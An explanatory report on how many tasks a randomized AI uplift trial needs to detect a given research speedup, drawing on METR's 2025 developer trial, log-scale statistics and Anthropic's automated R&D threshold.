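# How large an uplift trial must be to detect a given AI research speedup

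## What an uplift trial measures and what statistical power means

An uplift trial is a randomized experiment that compares people's work when AI is allowed and when it is not. Researchers have run such trials on programming, legal work, customer service, academic research and biological threats. When the outcome is the time a task takes, the result is a speedup multiple, which is the time needed without AI divided by the time needed with it. A speedup of 2x means the task takes half as long with AI. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that "uplift" is something of a misnomer, because not all of these trials find that AI improves performance.

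Speedup multiples matter for policy because a company or government can commit to act once AI accelerates AI research by some threshold multiple. Someone then has to establish whether AI has done so. Suppose the threshold is 2x and a trial reports a speedup of 1.6x, with some margin of error. Whether this result shows that the speedup is below the threshold depends on how wide the margin is and what exactly the 1.6x refers to.

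It is useful to work out the necessary trial size before the trial starts. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, include randomized comparisons among the metrics they want AI companies to track, but they warn that these take significantly more effort than capability tests or staff surveys. A team learns little from that effort if its margin of error is too wide to separate a 1.6x speedup from a 2x speedup.

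### Random assignment and the two arms

Suppose a company wants to know how much its AI tools speed up research engineering. A team lists 100 tasks (such as repairing a data pipeline, reproducing a published result, or finding out why a training run diverged) and shuffles the list. Engineers may use AI on the first 50 tasks but not on the other 50. Each condition is called an arm of the trial. The team records how long every task takes, from the start of work until a reviewer accepts the result.

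The shuffling makes the comparison informative. If engineers chose for themselves when to use AI, they would probably choose it for tasks where they expect it to help, and the gap between the arms would mix the effect of AI with the difference between the tasks. After a shuffle, the two sets of tasks differ only by chance, and statistical methods can estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce. The first arm permits AI but does not require it. A task still counts towards that arm if the engineer ignores the tools, so the trial measures the effect of having AI available.

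A trial can also assign people instead of tasks, so that each participant works in one condition throughout. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners in mid-2025 about 16 uplift studies, 15 of which were randomized trials with at least an AI arm and a control arm. Participant numbers ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. Biology was the most common field, so these sizes are a poor guide to what a trial of research speed would need, but they give an idea of the usual scale of uplift studies.

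### From percentages to multiples

Suppose the typical task in the example takes 4 hours without AI and 2.5 hours with it. The team could report that AI cut completion time by 37.5%, or that it produced a speedup of 1.6x. Studies usually report percentages, but thresholds are usually stated as multiples, so comparing them requires a conversion. If AI reduces the time by a share *s*, the multiple is 1/(1 − *s*). If AI increases the time by a share *a*, the multiple is 1/(1 + *a*).

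| Change in completion time with AI | Speedup multiple | Logarithm of the multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19% more | 0.84x | −0.17 |
| none | 1x | 0 |
| 20% less | 1.25x | 0.22 |
| 33% less | 1.5x | 0.41 |
| 37.5% less | 1.6x | 0.47 |
| 50% less | 2x | 0.69 |
| 67% less | 3x | 1.10 |
| 75% less | 4x | 1.39 |
| 90% less | 10x | 2.30 |

All of this is arithmetic, but the top row is also a real result. A 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI.

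Percentage time savings become misleading as speedups grow. Going from 50% to 60% less time raises the speedup from 2x to 2.5x, while going from 80% to 90% raises it from 5x to 10x. Everyday phrases like "50% faster" are worse because they can mean either half the time (2x) or 50% more work per hour (1.5x), and only the first meaning would meet a rule's 2x threshold for action.

### Why researchers analyse ratios as logarithms

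The last column of the table gives natural logarithms, which researchers usually use for the calculations. Going from a 1x to a 2x speedup halves the time a task needs, and going from 2x to 4x halves it again. The second step is twice as large as the first on the ordinary scale, but both steps are 0.69 on the logarithmic scale.

Averaging speedups without first taking logarithms can give contradictory results. Suppose AI halves the time for one task and doubles it for another, giving speedups of 2x and 0.5x. Their ordinary average is 1.25x, which suggests that AI speeds up work. But the ratios of time with AI to time without it are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25 and suggest that AI makes work take 25% longer. The logarithms of the speedups are +0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero and convert back to 1x, and the result is the same with either ratio. Averaging log speedups and converting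 back gives the geometric-mean speedup.

Taking logarithms also reduces the influence of an occasional very long task. If 49 tasks take 4 hours each and one takes 40, the long task raises the ordinary average by 18%, from 4 hours to 4.7, but raises the geometric mean by only about 5%.

A drawback of the geometric mean is that it gives every task the same weight, regardless of length. If AI leaves a one-hour task unchanged and cuts a 16-hour task to 4 hours, the speedups on the two tasks are 1x and 4x, and their geometric mean is 2x. The total-time speedup, meaning total hours without AI divided by total hours with AI for the same tasks, is 17/5, or 3.4x. Both numbers are correct, so anyone writing a rule with a 2x threshold needs to specify which one counts.

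In an actual trial nobody does the same task twice, so the team can't measure the speedup on any single task. Instead, it compares the average log time in each arm. In the example, these averages correspond to 4 hours and 2.5 hours. The difference between the log averages is 0.47, which converts back to a 1.6x speedup.

### Standard error, confidence interval and power

The following calculations illustrate how far the 1.6x could be off and are not results from any study. They assume 100 independent tasks split equally between the arms, the same proportional effect of AI on each task, and a task noise of 0.8. Task noise, written σ, is the standard deviation of log completion time that remains after adjusting for how hard each task looked beforehand. A value of 0.8 means that a task commonly takes between about 1/2.2 and 2.2 times as long as expected.

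If the team repeated the trial many times with fresh tasks, its estimate would vary randomly from trial to trial. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For an equal split, it is 2σ divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Here that is 2 × 0.8/10 = 0.16 on the logarithmic scale, or roughly 17% in either direction.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of trials. In the example, the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.78 on the logarithmic scale, or a speedup of 1.2x to 2.2x.

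The interval excludes 1x, so the team has good evidence that AI speeds up these tasks. If AI made no difference, an estimate this far from 1x would occur in about 0.3% of trials. But the interval includes 2x, so the team still doesn't know whether the speedup is below that threshold. If the true speedup were exactly 2x, around one trial in six would produce an estimate at least as far from 2x as this one. With 400 tasks, the standard error would halve to 0.08, and the same estimate of 1.6x would have an interval of about 1.4x to 1.9x, which excludes 2x.

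Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real difference of a stated size, and a team can estimate it before the trial begins. The significance level, normally 5%, is the chance the team accepts of declaring a difference when there is none. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that specialises in randomized trials of anti-poverty programmes, gives 80% as the usual target for power. A trial with 80% power still misses a real effect of the stated size one time in five.

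The guide also defines the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a trial has the desired power to detect. At 5% significance and 80% power, this is about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power; both numbers are slightly larger in small trials). For the 100-task trial, that is 2.8 × 0.16 = 0.45, or a speedup of 1.57x. If AI made these engineers 1.2 times as fast, the trial would have only about a 21% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, so a reader would learn very little from a report of "no significant effect".

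So far we have compared speedups with 1x, meaning no speedup, as most trials do. The rule requires a comparison with 2x, which is harder if the true speedup is 1.6x, because 1.6x lies 0.47 from 1x on the logarithmic scale but only 0.22 from 2x. The 100-task trial would then have an 84% chance of showing that AI helps but only a 29% chance of showing that the speedup is below 2x. A team that claims 80% power should therefore name the two multiples that it has 80% power to tell apart.

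### The wording of existing thresholds

The clearest real example of a 2x threshold is in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic considers its automated R&D threshold met in either of two situations. One is that its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. An uplift trial can't test this directly, because people do the work in both arms.

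The other situation is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in aggregate AI capabilities at twice both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, such that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

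Doubling, as defined in a footnote, means that a year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would make the gain about 81-fold rather than 18-fold, because progress is measured on a logarithmic scale, where 81 is twice as far from 1 as 9 is.

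The February 2026 version of the policy was less clear. It referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which readers pointed out could mean either overall capabilities or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in an April update that it meant capabilities. The current footnote adds that doubling productivity is different, "since doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress."

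The threshold concerns the pace of research progress, while an uplift trial measures how long tasks take. A trial that found a speedup of 1.6x, or of exactly 2x with a very narrow margin of error, would therefore not show whether Anthropic had met its threshold.

The words "observe or expect" also cover future models, whereas a trial can only time people working with models that already exist. In an amended share prospectus of November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the passage, in which the company says it based its determination on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." A day earlier, in documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold,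 though it called the assessment uncertain. As Zinner observes, the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained of much the same confusion in safety work generally, where people study how well users do with AI today but want to know how well they will do in a few years.

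The difficulty of an estimate close to the threshold also arises in practice. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. That figure comes from a trend in test scores rather than a trial, so it measures something much nearer to what the policy describes. But it leaves the cause open, because a trend can steepen for many reasons. Random assignment has an advantage here because both arms of a trial share the same company, staff and months, so none of these can explain a difference in completion times between them.

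## How much completion times vary: METR's 2025 trial

The 100-task example assumed a task noise of 0.8 without justification. The best available source for a realistic value is the METR trial in which AI made developers slower. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 developers on 246 of their own tasks and published enough detail to calculate how much the times varied.

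The trial tested tools from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Its headline result is a poor guide to how AI affects developers' speed now, and METR (2026) considers it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026. The variation in completion times should remain relevant for longer, because much of it comes from the work itself, as when a bug that looks simple takes all afternoon whatever tools the developer has.

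### How the trial worked

The participants had an average of five years of experience with the projects they worked on, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. It decided against bonuses for finished tasks, which could have tempted people to split tasks up or lower their standards.

Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and similar jobs, and broke up anything longer than about two hours where possible. For every task they forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without. Only then did a simulated coin flip decide whether they could use AI. The flips put 136 tasks in the AI-allowed arm and 110 in the AI-disallowed arm, an uneven split that makes the standard error less than 1% larger than an even one would. (METR randomized 25 early tasks by a different method. Leaving them out changes the result from 19% to 20%.)

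After a developer submitted the code for a task, another developer normally reviewed it. The task was complete once the first developer had made any changes the reviewer wanted. The average task took 2.0 hours. One example in the paper was fixing a text-processing function that mishandled repeated punctuation marks. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned by coin flip to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes.

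The 95% confidence interval for the 19% slowdown was 2% to 39%, or a speedup multiple of 0.98x to 0.72x. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had done so by 20%.

### The regression behind the 19%

Becker and colleagues did not simply compare the average times. They fitted this equation to the 246 tasks:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + ε

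AI equals 1 if the task was in the AI-allowed arm and 0 otherwise. In both arms, the forecast is the developer's estimate of how long the task would take without AI. α is the intercept.

The coefficient δ describes how actual times grow with forecasts. If δ is 1, a task with twice the forecast takes twice as long. If δ is lower, developers exaggerate the differences between their tasks. Fitting δ to the data lets the method work even if forecasts are consistently too high or too low. *The CESAW dataset* (2021), a much larger collection of records covering 61,817 tasks from software projects, suggests roughly what δ to expect. Actual time grew as the estimate to the power of 0.85, so doubling the estimate went with about 1.8 times as much work.

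The trial's main result is β, the average difference in log time between the arms for tasks with the same forecast. It was about 0.174, which means tasks took 19% longer with AI. The part of a task's log time that neither AI nor the forecast explains is ε, and its standard deviation is the task noise σ.

Becker and colleagues left developers' identities out of the equation because they explained very little of the variation in completion times once the forecasts were accounted for. This is presumably because developers who work slowly also forecast longer times.

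### Recovering the noise from the confidence interval

The calculation below estimates σ from the published interval and the sizes of the two arms. It assumes that tasks are independent and that noise is equal in both arms.

1. On the logarithmic scale, the ends of the interval are log(1.02) = 0.020 and log(1.39) = 0.329, so it is about 0.31 wide.
2. A 95% interval spans 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors. The standard error is therefore 0.31/3.92, or about 0.079.
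3. For arms of *n*₁ and *n*₂ tasks, the standard error is σ × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂). With 136 and 110 tasks, the square root is 0.128.
4. Dividing 0.079 by 0.128 gives a σ of about 0.62.

Because METR rounded the interval to whole percentages, σ could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.63. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a forum post that reanalyses the trial, gives a log effect of 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.080, which agrees with the first two steps. *Effect of AI on programming productivity* (Reinhart, 2025) describes the public data file, which lists the forecasts and times for all 246 tasks, so anyone can check σ more directly by running the regression.

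If the regression predicts a median time of 2 hours for a task, 0.62 means that about two-thirds of such tasks would take between 1 hour 5 minutes and 3 hours 43 minutes. One in twenty would take less than 36 minutes or more than 6 hours 44 minutes. The long tasks raise the average to about 2 hours 25 minutes.

Comparing one task done with AI to one done without it would therefore be nearly worthless. Even if AI made no difference and the two tasks looked equally hard, one would take at least twice as long as the other in about 43% of such pairs.

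The assumption of equal noise in both arms may not hold. *Design-System-Aware Development with AI* (2026) timed developers who built two detailed app interfaces on several platforms. AI cut the average time on one platform from 536 to 164 minutes, and across the study it reduced the spread between developers in minutes. That doesn't by itself show less noise, which here means the spread in the logarithms of the times, because cutting every time to a third would also cut the spread in minutes to a third without changing the spread in logarithms.

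If the logarithmic noise differed with and without AI, the 0.62 would be a blend of two values. METR's interval would still be valid because it uses HC3 standard errors, which allow for unequal noise. But the 19% would no longer describe both typical (geometric-mean) times and average times. For example, if σ were 0.7 with AI and 0.5 without, AI could leave the geometric-mean time unchanged and still raise the average time by 13%.

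### What the forecasts contributed

The developers were wrong about the effect of AI but fairly good at predicting which tasks would take a long time. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. Covariate adjustment uses prior information like these forecasts to reduce the variance in the outcome. If the correlation between forecast and outcome is ρ, adjustment removes a share ρ² of the variance. For tasks without AI, ρ² is 0.59² = 0.35, so adjusting for the forecasts removes roughly a third of the variance.

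We can estimate how much the forecasts helped by calculating the results without them, assuming that the correlation is about the same in logarithms as in minutes. Without the forecasts, σ would have been about 0.76 instead of 0.62, and the standard error 0.098 instead of 0.079. An interval around the same 19% would have run from −2% to +44%, so the result would not have been statistically significant. METR would have needed about 377 tasks to match the precision it got from 246. A forecast takes a developer very little time, while 130 more tasks at 2 hours each would have taken 260 hours.

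The assumption about logarithms seems reasonable. Forecasts of completion time without AI averaged 116 minutes in the AI-allowed arm, with a standard deviation of 80, and 106 minutes in the other arm, with a standard deviation of 63. If the forecasts are log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), the standard deviation of their logarithms is about 0.6. Together with the exponent of 0.85 from *The CESAW dataset*, this suggests that forecasts explain about 40% of the variance, so a third may be slightly too low.

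By those averages, random assignment also gave the AI-allowed arm slightly harder tasks, with forecasts about 9% longer. A difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28), but it makes AI look worse than it was. The raw average time was 34% higher with AI, compared with 19% in the regression, which corrects for the imbalance. Becker and colleagues attribute the gap between the two figures to this imbalance, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because dividing 1.34 by 1.09 still leaves a slowdown of about 22%. Much of the remaining difference could arise because the raw figure compares ordinary averages and the regression compares logarithms.

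METR is unlikely to have chosen its regression to get the answer it liked, because the alternatives in the paper show a similar slowdown. They include a regression without forecasts, one that uses the forecasts with AI instead, and one with a term for each developer. Still, 34% and 19% are far enough apart that a company whose obligations depend on the answer should publish its choice of regression before the trial starts.

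It is only safe to adjust for information from before random assignment. In one part of the *Echoes of AI* (2025) experiment, developers extended code that someone else had written with or without AI. Whether they finished in one uninterrupted session strongly influenced their completion time. But a task that takes longer has more chances to be interrupted, so if AI shortens tasks, it also prevents interruptions. Adjusting for interruptions in an uplift trial would then remove part of the effect that the trial is supposed to measure.

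Noise therefore depends partly on how a team designs and analyses its trial. McKenzie (2025), in *Reproducibility package for Designing And Analyzing Powerful Experiments*, argues that it's a mistake to talk about "the" power of an experiment, because the same sample size can give very different power depending on what the researchers measure and adjust for.

### Tasks by the same developer

METR's 246 tasks came from only 16 developers, who contributed between 2 and 28 tasks each. If one developer's tasks resemble each other, they provide less information than the same number of tasks from different developers. Researchers usually account for this by clustering the standard errors by developer, which allows for the possibility that errors may be correlated across one person's tasks.

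Becker and colleagues found that this gave intervals similar to the main one, largely because every developer worked in both arms, so a slow developer's tasks took longer in both. The remaining difference between developers is that AI may help some more than others, which a later section covers.

METR also tried a two-stage bootstrap, which draws 16 developers at random from the original 16, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks from each chosen developer in the same way and re-estimates the effect. Repeating this many times shows how much the result depends on who took part. The bootstrap interval was somewhat wider than the original interval, whose lower end was only +2%. Widening the original by about 13% on the logarithmic scale would be enough to include no effect.

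The right interval depends on the question. METR did not pick its developers at random from a larger population, and it assigned AI by task, so it argues that clustering isn't necessarily appropriate. That is fair if the question is how AI affected these 16 people. A company that wants to know about its whole research staff should include the uncertainty about who happened to take part.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* also considers what trials in other settings might find. One trial can't show how much results vary between trials, so the post estimates that variation from collections of medical and economic experiments. Using the economic collection, the interval for AI's average effect on completion time ran from 55% less to 193% more. I would not put much weight on those exact numbers, which depend heavily on the data from other experiments, but the post is right that a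 narrow interval applies only to the people and tasks in the trial.

### Errors in recorded time

The developers reported their own times. They were supposed to count only active work, so three days of waiting for a review followed by 20 minutes of changes would count as 20 minutes. Most also recorded their screens, so METR could check the reports. For the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% when calculated from the reported times and 25% when calculated from the length of the recordings.

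This is good evidence that the developers did not skew their reported times in favour of one arm. It is weaker evidence about random mistakes, which can be large for single tasks and still average out. Random mistakes matter little here. If reported times were typically off by 20%, perfect timekeeping would reduce σ only from 0.62 to about 0.58, assuming the mistakes are unrelated to how long the task took. A mistake that affects only one arm matters much more. If developers forgot a tenth of their working time on AI-allowed tasks and none on the others, the estimate would be off by about 10%, however many tasks the trial had.

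By the end of the study, 27 tasks had not been reviewed, so the time developers would spend on changes after review was missing. METR filled in the average for tasks in the same arm, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. As a test, it also filled in an hour for one arm and zero for the other, and the slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

Timekeeping has become harder since then. In a later study, some developers told METR they struggled to report their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Suppose a task takes 2 hours without AI. With AI, the developer spends 10 minutes on instructions and checks, and the agent runs for an hour in between. The speedup is 12x if only the developer's active time counts, but if the total time from start to finish counts, it is about 1.7x, which is below a 2x threshold.

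### Whether 0.62 is typical

Few studies report how much completion times vary on a logarithmic scale. The closest comparison comes from METR's benchmark of AI capabilities, which has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, with a few in AI research. METR has paid people to do many of these tasks under timed conditions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates a standard deviation of 0.78 in log completion time between people who succeeded at the same task. Roughly 80% of attempts fell within a factor of 3 of the task's "true" length.

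That is more noise than in the trial, even though everyone in the comparison did the same task, probably because these people differed in skill and had never seen the task before, whereas the trial's developers predicted their own work on code they knew. When no timed attempt was available, a METR researcher estimated the task's length, and the standard deviation of those estimates was 1.05. A team that wants useful forecasts should therefore ask the people who will do the work.

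A trial at Google by Elise Paradis and colleagues, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), gave 96 engineers the same programming task. Their times ranged from 4.4 to 271.1 minutes, with a mean of 104.4 and a standard deviation of 60.3. The paper labels the 60.3 a standard error, but that would imply a standard deviation of nearly 600 minutes, which is impossible with this range. If the times were log-normal, σ would be about 0.54. The real value is probably higher, because a log-normal distribution with this mean and σ would almost never produce a time as short as 4.4 minutes.

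METR's later study, which had over 800 tasks, reported separate intervals for returning and new developers. Those intervals give another rough estimate of σ, about 0.8, if the tasks were independent, split evenly between the arms and equally noisy in both groups.

| Data | Standard deviation of log time | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Becker and colleagues, adjusted for forecasts | 0.62 | calculated from the interval |
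| Becker and colleagues, without forecasts | 0.76 | calculated from the correlation |
| METR, later study of developers | about 0.8 | calculated from two intervals |
| METR, different people on the same benchmark task | 0.78 | reported |
| *How much does AI impact development speed?*, one task | 0.54 or more | calculated from the spread in minutes |

These numbers don't all measure quite the same thing, but 0.62 is towards the low end, and a trial of AI research is likely to be noisier. METR's developers deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard. Those 11 would probably have been among the longest, so the published times leave out part of the variation. The benchmark figure also leaves some out, because it counts only successful attempts. Research projects often fail, and their length is harder to predict than that of a small fix to familiar code.

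Very short and very long completion times may also be more common than a log-normal distribution with the same σ would imply. In a forum comment on METR's benchmark, Korenblit reports that a distribution with heavier tails fits people's completion times better. If so, one or two tasks could determine the result of a trial with a few dozen.

Before a trial, a company could estimate σ for its own staff by asking researchers to forecast how long their next hundred tasks will take and then recording the actual times. Without such data, 0.8 is a safer planning value than 0.62. If a team designs a trial for 80% power assuming σ is 0.62, but the true value is 0.8, the power falls to about 58%.

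## How many tasks each multiple requires

The 100-task trial described earlier had a 29% chance of showing that a true speedup of 1.6x was below a 2x threshold. With the same task noise of 0.8, raising that chance to 80% would take about 404 tasks. The required number of tasks depends only on the noise, the two multiples being distinguished and the error rates the team accepts.

The sample sizes here are calculated from that formula unless a source is named. The calculations assume independent tasks, two arms of equal size, equal noise in both arms and the same proportional effect of AI on every task. Most use a σ of 0.62, calculated from METR's 2025 trial. That value is optimistic for AI research.

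### The formula

Let R be the true speedup, R₀ the multiple that the team wants to rule out, and *n* the number of tasks in each arm. R₀ is 1 if the team wants to show that AI helps at all, and 2 if it wants to show that the speedup exceeds 2x.

1. The average log time in one arm has a standard error of σ/√*n*. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*).
2. The trial rules out R₀ if the confidence interval excludes it. The estimate must therefore land at least z₁ standard errors from ln R₀, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 5% significance, z₁ is 1.96.
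3. Estimates scatter around ln R. If ln R were exactly 1.96 standard errors from ln R₀, about half of all trials would fall short. Another z₂ standard errors of distance raises the success rate to the desired power. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84.
4. The distance between the two multiples, ln(R/R₀), must therefore equal (z₁ + z₂) × σ√(2/*n*).

Solving for *n* gives the number of tasks per arm:

*n* = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / (ln(R/R₀))²

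At 5% significance and 80% power, 2(z₁ + z₂)² is about 15.7. If σ is 0.8, multiplying by σ² gives a numerator of about 10, so a team can estimate the number of tasks it needs in each arm by dividing 10 by the square of the log distance. The whole trial needs twice as many.

*Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* (O'Keeffe, Ambler and Barber, 2017) gives the same formula for skewed outcomes in health care, except that each group has its own variance, so 2σ² becomes σ₁² + σ₂². It also shows how to calculate σ from the median and standard deviation before taking logs, which a company is more likely to have. If the times are log-normal with median *m* and standard deviation *s*, then σ² = ln(½ + √(¼ + *s*²/*m*²)). For example, a set of tasks with a median of 2 hours and a standard deviation of 1.6 hours has a σ of about 0.61 before any adjustment for forecasts.

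Comparing raw values instead of their logarithms would reduce the trial's power. In one simulation with 303 people per group and a median 10% higher in one group than in the other, power was 80% with logarithms and 64% with raw values.

The required sample size also depends on the error rates, which a later section covers. For example, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets the significance level at 0.5% for novel causal claims, which would increase the sample sizes below by about 70%.

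### Telling a speedup from no speedup

The table shows how many tasks each arm needs for an 80% chance of ruling out 1x.

| True speedup | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.62 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1x | 277 | 665 | 1,106 | 1,729 |
| 1.2x | 76 | 182 | 303 | 473 |
| 1.5x | 16 | 37 | 62 | 96 |
| 2x | 6 | 13 | 21 | 33 |
| 3x | 3 | 5 | 9 | 14 |

A 1.1x speedup is much smaller than the ordinary variation between tasks, so it only shows up in an average over many of them. Halving the random error in that average takes four times as many tasks. The required number of tasks is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the logarithm of the speedup, and halving that logarithm quadruples the sample.

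Medical trials also need more participants to detect smaller effects. In the examples that O'Keeffe and colleagues simulated, a trial needed 14 people per group when the medians differed by a factor of 1.5, 51 for a factor of 1.25, and 303 for a factor of 1.1.

At the other end of the table, 26 tasks are enough to detect a 2x speedup, in the sense of showing that AI helps, but too few to measure its size precisely. If such a trial estimated a speedup of exactly 2x, the confidence interval would run from about 1.2x to 3.2x.

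The smallest numbers are also slightly too low. The formula uses the normal distribution, which treats σ as known, but a real trial has to estimate σ from its own data. *Minimising sample size across analysis strategies in preclinical research* (2026) uses a more exact method, based on the noncentral t-distribution, to find the smallest sample whose power reaches the target. With a σ of 0.62, this raises the requirement from 37 to 38 tasks per arm for 1.5x, from 13 to 14 for 2x and from 5 to 7 for 3x. For 3x, five tasks per arm would give only about 69% power. O'Keeffe and colleagues suggest adding one or two people per group when samples are small.

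Adding two tasks doesn't make such a trial robust. Suppose one task in the AI-allowed arm takes ten times as long as expected because a server fails. With 13 tasks per arm, that would lower an estimate of 2x to about 1.7x. With 5 per arm, it would lower an estimate of 3x to 1.9x. Ten tasks are also too few to represent the work of a research organisation, which might include designing experiments, debugging training runs and writing up results. A team would be wise to run a few dozen tasks even if the formula gives a single-digit answer.

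### If the assumed noise is wrong

The number of tasks required grows with the square of σ. A team that plans for a σ of 0.62 and finds 1.0 needs 2.6 times as many tasks as it expected. At 0.4 it would need fewer than half as many as expected, but a σ that low is probably out of reach for ordinary research work. METR's trial had an estimated σ of 0.76 without forecasts. To reduce that to 0.4, developers' forecasts would have to correlate with actual times at about 0.85, but the actual correlation was around 0.6.

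Nobody knows σ exactly before a trial, so the table is more useful for judging whether the trial needs dozens or hundreds of tasks than for choosing between 37 and 40. Doyle, in *Quick guide to power calculations*, makes the same point about power calculations in general and recommends testing how the answer changes with the main assumptions. Refining the inputs further soon stops being worth the effort.

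A team can also revise the sample size while the trial is running. In a blinded re-estimation, a statistician estimates the noise from the completion times of, say, the first 40 tasks, without being told which were done with AI, and recalculates how many tasks the trial needs. The statistician can't see which arm is ahead, so the current result can't influence the decision to continue.

*A Unified Framework for Robust Blinded Sample Size Re-estimation* (Xu, Li and Friede, 2026) develops a version of this method that reduces the influence of extreme observations, which would suit completion times. In the paper's simulations, the false positive rate generally stayed close to the intended level.

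Pooling the arms inflates the estimate of σ, because the effect of AI is counted as noise. If AI doubles speed and the true σ is 0.62, the standard deviation of the pooled log times is about 0.71, and a team that took this for σ would run 31% more tasks than necessary. One correction that fits within the framework of Xu and colleagues treats the pooled data as a mixture of two groups separated by the effect the team planned for.

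### Telling 3x from 2x

With equal noise, distinguishing a 3x speedup from 2x requires 37 tasks per arm, the same number as distinguishing 1.5x from 1x. The formula depends only on the ratio R/R₀, which is 1.5 in both cases, so neither the wider gap between 2x and 3x nor the larger size of those speedups changes the number of tasks required.

A task that takes 120 minutes without AI takes 80 minutes at 1.5x, 60 minutes at 2x and 40 minutes at 3x. Going from 1x to 1.5x saves 40 minutes and going from 2x to 3x saves only 20, but both cut the remaining time by a third. If random variation is proportional to how long the work takes, it shrinks as the times do, so the 20-minute saving is as easy to detect as the 40-minute one.

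Such a trial compares work with AI to work without it, and 2x is only the speedup the team hopes to exclude from the confidence interval.

The equality fails if the noise changes as AI gets better. The noise might grow, for example, because AI helps much more with some tasks than with others. Suppose AI makes no difference to half the tasks and speeds up the other half by 9x, for a geometric mean of 3x. Times would then vary far more in the AI-allowed arm than in the other arm, and telling this 3x from 2x would take about 95 tasks per arm. Telling 1.5x from 1x in the equivalent case, where half the tasks speed up by 2.25x, would take only about 45. Differences between people add a further term, which the next section covers.

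Errors in recorded times could also add noise at higher multiples. A 10-minute error is an eighth of an 80-minute task but a quarter of a 40-minute task. Forecasts of how long a task would take without AI may also predict its time with AI less well, so adjusting for them would remove less of the variation.

Noise might instead shrink if AI takes over the unpredictable parts of the work, such as hunting for a bug, and leaves people with routine checking. If σ were 0.62 without AI and 0.4 with it, telling 3x from 2x would take 26 tasks per arm. If σ with AI were 1.0, it would take 67. A team whose pilot used a much weaker AI system should therefore measure the noise again before relying on the old value.

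When one arm is noisier, giving it more of the tasks helps a little. The best split is in the ratio of the two arms' standard deviations. With a σ of 1.0 in one arm and 0.62 in the other, the noisier arm would get 62% of the tasks, and the trial would need about 5% fewer tasks in total than with an even split. J-PAL's guide mistakenly recommends the ratio of the variances, which gives exactly the same precision as an even split.

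### When the true speedup is close to the threshold

The number of tasks required depends much less on the threshold than on how far the true speedup is from it. The table below gives the number of tasks per arm needed for an 80% chance of showing whether the speedup is above or below the threshold, again with a σ of 0.62.

| True speedup | Threshold of 1.5x | Threshold of 2x | Threshold of 3x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
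| 1x | 37 | 13 | 5 |
| 1.2x | 122 | 24 | 8 |
| 1.6x | 1,449 | 122 | 16 |
| 1.8x | 182 | 544 | 24 |
| 2x | 73 | impossible | 37 |
| 2.5x | 24 | 122 | 182 |
| 3x | 13 | 37 | impossible |
| 4x | 7 | 13 | 73 |

Confirming that the speedup is above 1.5x takes about 73 tasks per arm if the true speedup is 2x, but about 1,450 if it is 1.6x. Showing that a true 1.6x speedup is above 1x would take only 28 per arm. If the true speedup is exactly 1.5x, no sample size is enough, because there is no difference to detect.

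*Adapting power calculations to include a superiority margin* (Bishara, 2024) shows the same pattern for medical trials. In one example, showing that a treatment has some effect requires 63 patients per group. Showing that the effect is larger than half its true size requires 251 per group, and showing that it is larger than 90% of its true size requires 6,272.

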